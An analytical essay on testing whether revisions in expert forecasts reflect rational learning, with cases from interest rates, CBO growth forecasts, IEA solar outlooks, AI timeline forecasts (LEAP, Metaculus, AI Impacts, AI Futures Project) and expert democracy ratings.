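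They also tried much vaguer starting beliefs. The underreaction remained, the errors were about as large on average, and the simulated forecasters still beat the real ones by about 3%. This supports the claim that the real forecasters had no easy way to do better, though the vaguer beliefs matched the behaviour of long-term bond yields much less closely.

The most informative test used 500 histories, each as long as the real one, that Farmer and colleagues simulated from a known process. Forecasters whose initial beliefs were centred on the truth showed no anomalies on average. Those who initially thought that changes fade faster than they do underreacted (coefficients between 0.18 and 0.41), while those who initially thought that changes last longer than they do overreacted (about −0.5). After almost 70 years of learning, the underreacting group's estimates were still well below the true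 values.

### Forecasts of economic growth

The second application gave the opposite sign. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) provides the US Congress with economic growth forecasts for several years ahead. Between 1976 and 2019, its forecasts for the coming year were good, but those for three years ahead were unrelated to actual growth. At four and five years ahead, growth tended to be lower when the CBO had forecast higher growth. When it raised a four-year forecast by one point, growth ended up on average 1.63 points below the new forecast.

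Such errors can arise when a forecaster treats a lasting loss as temporary. She raises her growth forecasts after bad news and then has to lower them. After the 2008 recession, for example, the CBO expected the economy to grow unusually fast to make up lost ground, but growth was modest.

Farmer and colleagues applied the same method, using a model in which some shocks to output are permanent and others fade. The simulated forecasters also overreacted at long horizons, with a coefficient of −1.22 at five years, compared with −1.46 for the CBO. The fit is looser than for interest rates. At two years ahead, the simulated forecasts were too high by 1.65 points on average, and the CBO's by only 0.27. But the negative coefficient shows that learning about the long run doesn't always produce smooth upward or downward runs, so a panel that overreacts could still be learning rationally.

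### How forecasters revise the long run

Farmer and colleagues inferred this learning from forecasts of up to five years. Crump, Eusepi and colleagues (2025) at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied longer forecasts in *How Do We Learn About the Long Run?*, using individual answers to the Blue Chip Economic Indicators survey from 1998 to 2016. About 50 banks, manufacturers and consulting firms respond, and twice a year they forecast 16 quantities as far as 7 to 11 years ahead.

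Almost all of these forecasters revised their longest forecasts over time, which suggests they did not believe they knew the long run. For growth, the typical forecaster's long-run figure varied by about 10% of its average. The forecasters also disagreed persistently. Those who were most optimistic about six years ahead were usually the most optimistic about 7 to 11 years ahead, but not necessarily about the current year.

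Crump and colleagues then checked whether long-run revisions followed short-run ones, using the years 1998 to 2006, when they could track the same forecasters from survey to survey. For all 16 quantities, forecasters who revised their short-run view of the economy also revised their long-run forecasts. For ten of the 16, long-run revisions also depended on revisions to short-run forecasts of other quantities. Long-run forecasts of company profits, for example, depended much more on what forecasters had learned about unemployment, growth and interest rates than on revisions to their short-run profit forecasts. Forecasters would revise this way if they thought that a surprise today might be partly a lasting change, and that the economy's trends were connected.

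The study shows that professionals treat the long run as uncertain and keep revising their forecasts of it, as the learning explanation requires. It does not address whether the forecasters were rational. Someone who carelessly extends every recent development into the distant future would also revise both forecasts together, and a change of mood could produce the same pattern.

Testing one question at a time can be misleading if forecasters use news about one quantity to revise their forecasts of another. A regression on a single series then mixes their responses to several kinds of news, and Crump and colleagues argue that its slope can't establish underreaction or overreaction. They count the interest-rate model of Farmer and colleagues as incomplete, since it uses only past interest rates.

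### Solar power and the outlooks that kept rising

The International Energy Agency's (IEA) solar power projections, published every year in its *World Energy Outlook*, are a well-known run of revisions in one direction. According to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), from the environmental group Greenpeace's Unearthed, the 2002 to 2010 editions projected that the world would add 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2015, but it added 50 GW. CleanTechnica's *World Energy Outlook Underestimates Renewables* (2014) found that every edition from 2006 to 2013 projected more solar and wind capacity than the one before. If each revision were equally likely to go up or down, the seven revisions between those eight editions would all go up one time in 128.

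The evidence that the IEA underestimated solar power doesn't depend on campaigners, who have an interest in making the agency look bad. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, energy researchers at LUT University in Finland, describe in pv magazine their study of every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022. They found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those of solar power were far too low. *Beyond 2050* (2025), a study of how long solar and wind equipment lasts, also describes the IEA's solar scenarios as consistent underestimates.

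*A quick investigation of solar PV projections* explains that the agency raised the starting point of its projections every year to match the new data, but hardly changed the trend from there. The table compares each of five projections with the additions on record at the time.

| Edition of the outlook | Projected additions | Latest recorded additions |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2010s | Average of 26 GW a year for 23 years | 27.4 GW (2011) |
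| 2015 | Average of 34.4 GW a year to 2040 | 40 GW (2014) |
| 2016 | Average of 47.3 GW a year | 50 GW (2015) |
| 2018 | Decline to 90 GW a year by 2035 | 97 GW (2017) |
| 2025 | Average of 540 to 650 GW a year to 2035 | 593 GW (2024) |

The three oldest projections come from two articles in a Norwegian climate magazine, Energi og Klima's *IEA misses the point on solar* and Energi og Klima's *Why IEA still misses out on the solar expansion*. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported the 2018 figure and TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* the 2025 one. The recorded additions for 2014 and 2017 are the agency's own, from IEA's *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*

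Every projection is close to the latest recorded figure, but additions grew by about 27% a year between 2011 and 2024. If a forecaster always projects the latest figure and the quantity grows by 27% a year, each revision is 1.27 times as large as the last. The panelist who learned about a one-time shift made smaller and smaller revisions because she was closing a fixed gap. Revisions that keep growing suggest that the forecaster has missed a growth rate, so a new gap opens every year. A rational learner should eventually notice this and raise her trend as well as her starting point, as the simulated interest-rate forecasters did. The outlooks hardly did so for over a decade, which makes them a poor example of rational learning about a real change.

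In the agency's defence, rapid growth does level off eventually, and *Beyond 2050* itself models solar capacity with a logistic curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then flattens. The outlooks' main projections were also scenarios based on policies that governments had adopted or announced, not forecasts of what would happen, so the martingale property doesn't apply to them. If governments keep adopting new policies, the scenarios will keep rising even if the agency expected those policies all along.

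The agency's shorter-range reports do contain forecasts, and it revised those upward too. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021) reports that the forecast for wind and solar additions in 2021 rose by nearly 40% in a year, after the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted construction less than the agency had expected. *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* (Gabbatiss, 2022) reports that in December 2022 the agency expected 76% more growth in renewables than it had two years earlier. Much of that increase reflected policies that governments introduced after Russia invaded Ukraine, which nobody could have known about in 2020. Real news and slow learning therefore both pushed the forecasts up, and the size of the revisions doesn't show how much each contributed.

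pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that the IEA then changed direction, cutting its forecast for solar additions between 2025 and 2030 to about 3.6 terawatts (3,600 GW), partly because of slowdowns in China and the United States. The agency still expected a record year in 2025.

### Runs that turned round

Interest rates climbed through the 1960s and 1970s, peaked in the early 1980s and then fell for decades. Farmer and colleagues compared their simulated forecasters' estimate of the slow trend at each date with the estimate the forecasters would make later from the full record. The earlier estimates were too low until the early 1980s, and too high from then until close to the end of the record. In both periods, the forecasters underestimated how long the movement would last.

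A slope test would have given a positive result in both periods, because it doesn't depend on the direction of the revisions. A reversal also doesn't cancel the result in a test of the whole record. If forecasts rise for ten waves and then fall for ten, only the pair of revisions at the turning point has opposite signs, and all the other pairs push the slope upward.

Oil prices also reversed after rising steeply in the 1970s. Long-run projections made around 1980 generally showed them rising for decades more, but prices slid in the early 1980s and collapsed in 1986, and forecasters repeatedly lowered their projections. Nordhaus's tests picked up this kind of series of revisions in the same direction.

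A researcher who took the run of rising forecasts as a sign of lasting change would have been right about solar power in 2010, since annual additions have grown more than twentyfold, but would have been proved wrong about interest rates within a few years of 1980. The positive slope accompanied a real movement both times, but it did not show whether the movement would last. To judge that, the researcher would have needed evidence about the movement itself, such as falling equipment costs for solar power and the Federal Reserve's campaign against inflation for interest rates.

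## Applying the tests to AI expert forecasts

Four public records show how forecasts about AI have moved, but each lacks something that the tests need. LEAP asked the same people twice about AI's impact in 2040. Metaculus displays a crowd's median date for the arrival of general AI and updates it as people change their forecasts. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times. The members of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, have published their changing estimates.

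| Record | Same people each time? | Same target each time? | Revisions per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, AI's impact in 2040 | Yes | Yes | One |
| Metaculus, arrival of general AI | No, forecasters come and go | Yes, but the answers are dates | Many, but the headline figure is the crowd's median |
| AI Impacts, arrival of human-level AI | No | Yes, but the answers are dates | None |
| AI Futures Project, arrival of AGI | Yes, two people | Partly, because the milestone and the conditions changed | About ten |

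### LEAP's rating of AI's impact in 2040

LEAP's question uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards stand at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. Panelists divided 100 points among the levels in the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these average ratings:

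| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The first check is whether the average revision differs from zero. At least 204 of the 264 matched respondents were experts, because LEAP had only 60 superforecasters. If individual experts' revisions have a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels, the average across 204 experts has a standard error of about 0.06. A rise of 0.20 is about three times that, so the experts as a group did move up.

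That calculation treats the 204 experts as independent. If shared news gives their revisions a correlation of 0.1, the panel is equivalent to about ten independent experts, the standard error is 0.3, and a move of 0.20 in nine months is ordinary. The rise is therefore compatible with efficient forecasts. With only one revision per person, we can't test whether one revision predicts the next.

The institute also reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier rating, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level. "Participants" could mean only the 264 or could include the public, and the number of people affects the result of a sign test, which counts only the direction of each change. Among 264 people, the shares mean about 40 rises and 29 falls. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time, so the large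 revisions would show no clear upward tilt. Among 1,000 people, the same shares mean 150 rises and 110 falls, and a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

The sizes of the shares suggest that they may include the public. If revisions follow a bell curve, a split of 15% to 11% corresponds to an average revision of about 0.08, close to the public's 0.07. The 264 experts and superforecasters revised by about 0.24 on average, which would correspond to about 19% rising and 7% falling by more than a level. Revisions may not follow a bell curve, so the institute would have to publish the counts for each group to settle the matter.

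### How much of the movement is noise

The published figures also allow a rough movement test. In spring 2026 the average expert put 35% on level 8, 24% on level 9 and 11% on level 10, leaving 30% for the lower levels. For the average rating to be 8.06, that 30% must have a mean of about 6.7, which gives the whole distribution a variance of about 1.3.

Part of this variance is disagreement between experts. Murphy and colleagues found that, across LEAP's questions, a forecaster's own uncertainty accounts for 49% of the variation and disagreement for the other 51%. If the same split holds here, a typical expert's own variance is about 0.65. For a rational expert, this also equals the expected sum of her squared revisions between now and when she learns the answer.

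If 26% of experts revised by more than one level, the average squared revision was at least 0.26, even if nobody else changed their forecast. That would be two fifths of the total squared revision expected by the end of 2040, reached in nine months, about a twentieth of the time from the first wave. At an even pace, the average would have been about 0.03. Experts may be steadier than the public, in which case 26% overstates how many of them made large revisions, but the share would have to be about an eighth as large, roughly 3%, to match the even pace.

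So most of the individual movement is probably answer noise or overreaction. Carelessness probably doesn't explain so much noise, because the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote explanations averaging 92 words. The scale is a more likely source. An expert who has to say whether AI's importance will be closer to that of electricity or farming has little to base the answer on, and may reasonably answer differently in June and in April.

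The examples shown to panelists may also have varied between waves. Murphy and colleagues illustrate a "technology of the millennium" with the printing press and the Industrial Revolution, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute used agriculture in its account of the eighth wave. Before anyone compares the two waves, the institute should confirm that panelists saw the same examples both times.

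### What the other groups add

The public serves as a crude placebo group. Its average forecast hardly moved, so a general change in Americans' mood about AI probably doesn't explain the rise in the experts' forecasts. A change of mood among people who follow AI closely could still explain it.

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups, from 0.36 levels to 0.17. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely level in 2025 (38%) and "technology of the century" in 2026 (43%). The institute published the first-wave results in November 2025, so the superforecasters could have learned from the experts or conformed to them. They could also have read the same news. Only a randomised comparison could distinguish these explanations, and LEAP hasn't reported one.

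The institute doesn't appear to have repeated the question since. The ninth wave covered major risks. The tenth, from June 16 to July 7, 2026, covered health, wealth and happiness, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

That wave contains a good candidate for a placebo question. Forecasters predicted average life satisfaction around the world under slow and rapid AI progress. It was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and the median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 or 5.6 in most groups and scenarios. Since panelists think AI will make little difference to life satisfaction, a later rise in these forecasts would suggest that their mood had improved.

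The tenth wave also asked experts for several forecasts assuming slow or rapid progress. If LEAP asked for the 2040 rating in the same way, a researcher could tell whether an expert had raised her answer because she now thinks rapid progress is more likely or because she expects the same progress to have a greater effect.

### Metaculus and the date of general AI

Metaculus has one question on when the first "weakly general" AI system will be announced and another, with stricter criteria, on the first general AI system. Anyone can register, submit a forecast and change it on any day. The site publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

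None of the tests applies directly to that median. The group of forecasters changes, and the researcher can't tell whether the median moved because people revised their forecasts or because some left. The forecasts are also dates, which move later as time passes even if the forecasters' yearly chance of arrival stays the same. Suppose the median was 20 months away and moved 16 months later over the next 11 months. An unchanged yearly chance would account for 11 of those 16 months. The other five lower the implied rate of arrival from 42% a year to 33%, a smaller loss of confidence than the 16-month slip suggests.

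If a forecast date slips and is back where it started a year later, views may still have changed, because the event is now a year closer.

Individual Metaculus forecasts can be much more useful. For example, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, gave a 30% chance in 2018 that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and 40% in early 2020. The project tentatively converts these probabilities into median dates of 2070 and 2050. The ten-point revision becomes a 20-year shift because both medians fall after 2040 and so depend on a guess about the decades after it. Assuming a constant hazard rate instead would give medians of 2061 and 2047.

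The tests require a history of each user's probabilities for fixed dates. Without it, a shift in the Metaculus median is weak evidence about whether anyone learned anything.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, asks researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues report that the median answer moved from 2061, in the results that Grace and others published in 2018, to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Nearly all of this shift came after the 2022 survey, in which the median was still 2060.

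| Survey | Median date | Years away | Implied yearly rate of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 1.5% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 1.8% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2.9% |

Expert opinion, measured by rates, was already changing between 2016 and 2022, even though the forecast date barely moved. Over the next year, the rates changed about as much as they would have in two decades at the earlier pace.

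Each survey drew a new sample, so individual revisions can't be computed, and a change in the median may come from a change in who responded. Suppose researchers who entered the field before the chatbot boom expect human-level AI around 2060, newcomers expect it around 2040, and neither group changes its mind. If newcomers grow from 40% to 60% of respondents, the median jumps from the earlier group's range to the newcomers' range. This matters more the more a field grows between surveys, and AI research has grown very fast.

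Sarma and colleagues leave open whether the shift is genuine updating or the habit, which other researchers identified in 2014, of placing AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead. The surveys fit the habit badly. In 2016, a group with that habit would have given a date between 2031 and 2041, but the median was 2061. The median first came within 25 years in 2023, when it was 24 years away. The habit will now be hard to rule out, because in 2026 any median from 2041 to 2051 fits it, including the 2050 that LEAP's experts gave for AGI. Only a median outside the 15-to-25-year range, or one that stayed at the same date for many years, would count against it.

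The record therefore supports a claim about the field: AI researchers who answered in 2023 expected human-level AI sooner than those who answered in 2022. To find out whether individuals changed their minds, AI Impacts could invite its earlier respondents to answer again and analyse their answers separately.

### The AI Futures Project's two forecasters

Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland are known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI development that they published with others in April 2025. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Their medians come from the AI Futures Project, except in the last row, which is based on the shift of about a year and a half that *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported for both of them.

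| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

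Both forecasters moved their medians later during 2025 and earlier in spring 2026. Kokotajlo kept his median at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, but because that date was getting closer, the implied rate of arrival nearly doubled, from 15% a year to 28%. The rate had halved to 14% by January 2026 and risen to 22% by April.

Several newspapers, including The Guardian, exaggerated the shift to later dates by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with a median, or a date based on median assumptions, from the new one. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its median is later than its most likely year, so this comparison would show a delay even if the forecast hadn't changed.

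The slope test can be run here, but its results are fragile. With the intercept set to zero, the slope of revisions from January 2024 onwards is 0.49 for Kokotajlo and 0.17 for Lifland. Adding one forecast that the table leaves out, Lifland's median of 2035 from mid-2024, raises his slope to 0.50. The forecasts were not collected at regular intervals, and people tend to publish a forecast when it has changed, so the number of revisions depends partly on how often somebody asked.

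Kokotajlo and Lifland are also not independent forecasters. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved to 2028 mainly because an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic convinced him. Lifland attributes his 2024 move to 2035 at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines, which could reflect learning or herding.

### What their reasons show

The written reasons are the best part of this record. Lifland revised his forecast in July 2022 because he and the crowd had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. Most of his later revisions came at least partly from the group's own forecasting models. In December 2024, early versions of one model led him to forecast an earlier date. Its final versions did so again in April 2025, and in July 2025 corrections to the model led him to forecast a later one. Correcting a model is a good reason to revise a forecast, but the correction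 isn't new evidence about the world, so a run of revisions that follows one model's construction and repair is weak evidence about AI.

In explaining his February 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo said he suspected that the argument had convinced him because events such as an apparent slowdown in the gains from training larger models had already shaped his intuitions.

In spring 2026, by contrast, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier, citing METR's improved measurements, results for three new models and faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Together with smaller changes, this evidence brought forward their median dates for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028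 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Kokotajlo made a different kind of adjustment when he cut his estimate of how long a task an Automated Coder must be able to complete. He lowered it from three years of human work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady doubling time of four months, reaching a threshold three times lower takes about six months less, which is roughly a third of his whole revision. An impressive model can be evidence about how much ability is enough. But the model's prominence in the news could also have made the threshold seem closer, and his earlier remark about his intuitions makes this a real possibility.

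The next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), moved the median forecasts for an Automated Coder to November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland, but it also changed the question. All forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which rules out a government slowdown, for example. The forecasters had not been clear about this before, and some had already been assuming it. Any forecaster who had been allowing for a slowdown would get an earlier date from the new condition alone, so the August figures can't be compared with the April ones without knowing which assumption each forecaster had made before.

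In August the group also estimated the Automated Coder date in three ways, from METR's time horizons, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates for Kokotajlo, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three himself, and the group concedes that it may have unconsciously leaned towards its existing views. The three estimates could therefore share the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

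### A surprise in November

The two forecasters revised their forecasts again in November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown in development. They define its arrival as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

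The largest cause was a METR report that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, they had put the chance of a factor that high by November at less than 4%, even under their fastest model.

About one in 25 events that a good forecaster rates at 4% should happen, so a single one is weak evidence against the August forecast. The size of the surprise also depends on METR's central estimate of 2 times the historical rate, and METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Raising 2 to the power 0.8 gives 1.74, which matches the group's factor. The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.4 at the high end. If the true factor was 1.2, the August models may not have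 been far off. A panelist who took 1.7 as settled would have treated an uncertain estimate as strong evidence.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi sees the revisions after the METR report as people making up for earlier failures to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their pace of work. If so, the forecasts were inefficient, because the forecasters had the information before they used it. This criticism is partly fair. In August Kokotajlo had a survey in which Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them four times as fast, and he put the speed-up for programmers at two. But he had reason to discount the survey, since employees may overrate their own tools. A report from an outside organisation reduces that doubt, and an efficient forecaster should update when a biased source gets independent support.

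thezvi also worries that some people have now gone too far, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If he is right on both counts, the forecasters first underreacted and then overreacted, and forecasts made after November should drift later again. If the METR report justified the move, they should not drift either way on average. Two people and one event can't decide the question, but the group's habit of publishing updates every few months will make it possible to see how much of the November shift survives.

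### Forecasts with known outcomes

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants forecast risks to humanity and nearer-term events, some of which have already come due. The institute announced the first accuracy results in September 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). According to its later summary, both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks, MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts).

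Lifland's July 2022 revision concerned two of the same benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. Forecasters could therefore see that summer that progress on them was outpacing forecasts, and Lifland responded by moving his median AGI date ten years earlier.

LEAP's panelists repeated the mistake in late 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on December 20, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030.

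The experts' forecasts did miss, but the small test makes the miss look larger than it was. According to a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's post, the score came from a set of 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 about one time in 20, and the question counts the best score of any model, which makes a high score by chance more likely. The experts could have allowed for this, since the rules stated that the highest score would count.

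Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider set of forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's selection is more credible because it includes his own March 2025 forecasts, which also underestimated progress, though he did choose which forecasts to score.

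If a forecaster uses all her information, her errors on unrelated questions should not all point the same way. Here the errors do point the same way, across different benchmarks and forecasts made between 2022 and 2025. But the questions are closely related because they all depend on a single trend in AI capabilities, so the errors amount to one prolonged surprise rather than many separate ones. Still, the error has persisted, which is a reason to expect upward revisions on benchmark questions, as the earlier regressions of errors on revisions would suggest.

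### Whether the revisions caught up

By the spring of 2026, LEAP's panelists had seen the LiveCodeBench result, and many had raised their rating of AI's impact. But their forecasts of METR's time horizons still lagged behind the recent trend. The record in April was 1.5 hours at 80% success. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours.

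The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies that the record would double about every seven months. Earlier the same month, Kokotajlo and Lifland had used METR's data to estimate doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months, which would give about 6.4 and 5.5 hours. The record reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

The longer-range forecasts implied a much sharper slowdown. The median expert gave an even chance that a model would reach eight hours by 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The steps from 1.5 to 3.4 hours and from 3.4 to 8 hours are each about 1.2 doublings, but the medians imply that the first would take eight months and the second about four years. The median expert may be a different person on each question, and some experts may have expected progress to stall. But nothing in the recent data suggested a reason for such an abrupt slowdown.

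The panel's later forecasts on coding and software tasks had not caught up with progress by May 2026. LEAP's reported waves include each of these two questions only once, so nobody outside the institute can yet say whether the experts who forecast 3.4 hours have since raised their answers, or by how much.

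## When panel drift is evidence of gradual social change

Suppose a panel's upward drift has passed the checks so far. Answers to the placebo questions didn't change, the revisions lasted after the headlines faded, and noise and herding can't explain them. The experts have probably learned something, but it may concern only AI, so society may not be changing.

Three claims need separate evidence: that experts learned something, that AI is more capable than they had thought, and that work, institutions or human control are changing. The METR results that led Kokotajlo and Lifland to change their forecasts in spring 2026 support the claim about capability. They aren't evidence of social change, because they would have been the same if no company had ever used the models.

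### Splitting a revision into AI and society

LEAP's scenario forecasts can help separate the last two claims. In LEAP's ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the cybercrime losses the FBI will report for 2031. The figure for 2025 was nearly $21 billion. The median expert forecast was $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

Suppose an expert holds both of these forecasts and gives rapid progress a 25% chance. For simplicity, assume that progress will be either slow or rapid, and treat the two figures as averages. Her overall forecast is 0.75 × 46 + 0.25 × 70 = $52 billion. A year later she says $58 billion. She may have changed her mind about AI and now give rapid progress a 50% chance, since 0.5 × 46 + 0.5 × 70 = 58. Or she may have changed her mind about how criminals, banks and their customers would behave, so that she still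 gives rapid progress a 25% chance but expects losses of $94 billion if it happens, since 0.75 × 46 + 0.25 × 94 = 58.

If q is the chance of rapid progress, and R and S are her forecasts under rapid and slow progress, her revision splits exactly into two parts:

revision = (q₁ − q₀)(R₀ − S₀) + [q₁(R₁ − R₀) + (1 − q₁)(S₁ − S₀)]

The part before the square brackets comes from her view of AI progress, and the part inside them comes from her view of its effects. Even if the second part is large, it reflects only her beliefs about the future, so evidence that society is already changing has to come from outside the panel.

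### The dispute over expert-rated democracy

Political scientists have faced the same problem with democracy, which also changes slowly and is hard to measure. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) asks thousands of experts to score countries on specific questions, such as how free the press is. Its average score and Freedom House's both fell modestly in the decade to 2021.

*Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) compared these expert scores with facts that take little judgement to record. Ruling parties were losing elections about as often as they had since the late 1990s. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who had reached a term limit tried to evade it in 60 of 234 cases, with no clear trend. More journalists were in jail than in 2000, but killings of journalists had fallen since about 2008. An average of 12 objective indicators generally kept rising after 2000, while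 the expert scores dipped.

Little and Meng suggested that the experts' standards had changed. In their model, the change in the average score equals the real change plus the change in any influence that all the experts share, such as heavier media coverage. V-Dem's statistical method corrects for some experts being harsher than others, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time. The number of reported backsliding events per affected country more than doubled between 2000 and 2018. Little and Meng accept that leaders may instead have switched to subtler methods that their indicators miss, but they would then expect those leaders to be winning more elections, and they find no such increase.

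In reply, V-Dem researchers Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues reported in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that between 2012 and 2022 scores clearly fell in 32 countries, clearly rose in 11 and did not change significantly in more than 100. If every expert had become equally more pessimistic, scores would have fallen more evenly. V-Dem also lets experts correct their old scores each year. Fewer than 1.4% changed any from 2019 on, and those who did were not systematically harsher. However, experts may leave old scores alone out of habit and still judge the current year more harshly.

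The declines were most common in freedom of expression, censorship and the repression of civil society, and least common in the conduct of elections. This pattern is consistent with both real decline and expert pessimism. A clever autocrat would put pressure on the press and leave elections alone. A pessimistic expert would also find it easier to mark down press freedom, because there is less to count than in elections.

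Knutsen and colleagues also criticised the objective indicators. On one seven-step scale of competition for seats in parliament, the five lowest steps all describe countries where the opposition won no seats, so a democracy could decline a lot before its score fell. In 43% of cases, at least a quarter of the indicators were missing. Little and Meng answered in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that they had never meant their index to score individual countries, and that none of the replies directly tested for a bias that changes over time.

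In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues used observable facts to predict the scores of three democracy indices. The predicted scores showed no change or at most a modest decline, with backsliding that began later and was weaker than in some of the original scores. Two of the four researchers had also signed the V-Dem reply, which makes the result harder to dismiss as partisan.

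### An experiment on pessimism

In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) tested whether thinking about the global trend in democracy changes how experts rate their own country. They surveyed 334 of V-Dem's experts, 88% of whom thought that democracy had declined around the world. About half answered a question on the global trend before one on their own country, and the rest answered in the opposite order. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase), the experts who answered the global question first rated their own country's trend at 0.31 and the others at 0.35, a difference that chance could easily produce.

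The experts also rated trends in their country's restaurants, and the global question did lower those ratings, from 0.71 to 0.63. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that pessimism can spill over, but not into the experts' own subject. The evidence for that exception is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on democracy runs from −0.11 to 0.02, so an effect as large as the one on restaurants is still possible. And both groups had already read years of news, so one extra question can't have made them much more pessimistic.

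The same study found that the more pessimistic the experts were about the world, the more they had marked down their own country since 2012. The link was 0.05 across all V-Dem questions and 0.12 across the eight that the researchers judged vaguest and most open to bias. A panel as pessimistic as this one would typically lower a score by 0.03, on a scale where the largest possible fall is 1. An equally optimistic panel would raise it by 0.04.

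Marquardt and colleagues call the effect minor because differences between countries and questions are far larger. That is right for one country's score, but in a worldwide average those differences largely cancel, while a shared pessimism remains. The average change these experts recorded was also −0.03, so if pessimism caused the whole link, a neutral panel would have recorded almost no decline. The causation may instead run the other way, with experts judging the world by the country they know best.

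### What a repeated survey adds

Bright Line Watch has asked American political scientists to rate US democracy from 0 to 100 since 2017. Its report *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) shows that the average rating fell from 67 in November 2024 to 55 in February 2025 and 53 in April, then rose to 60 by July 2026.

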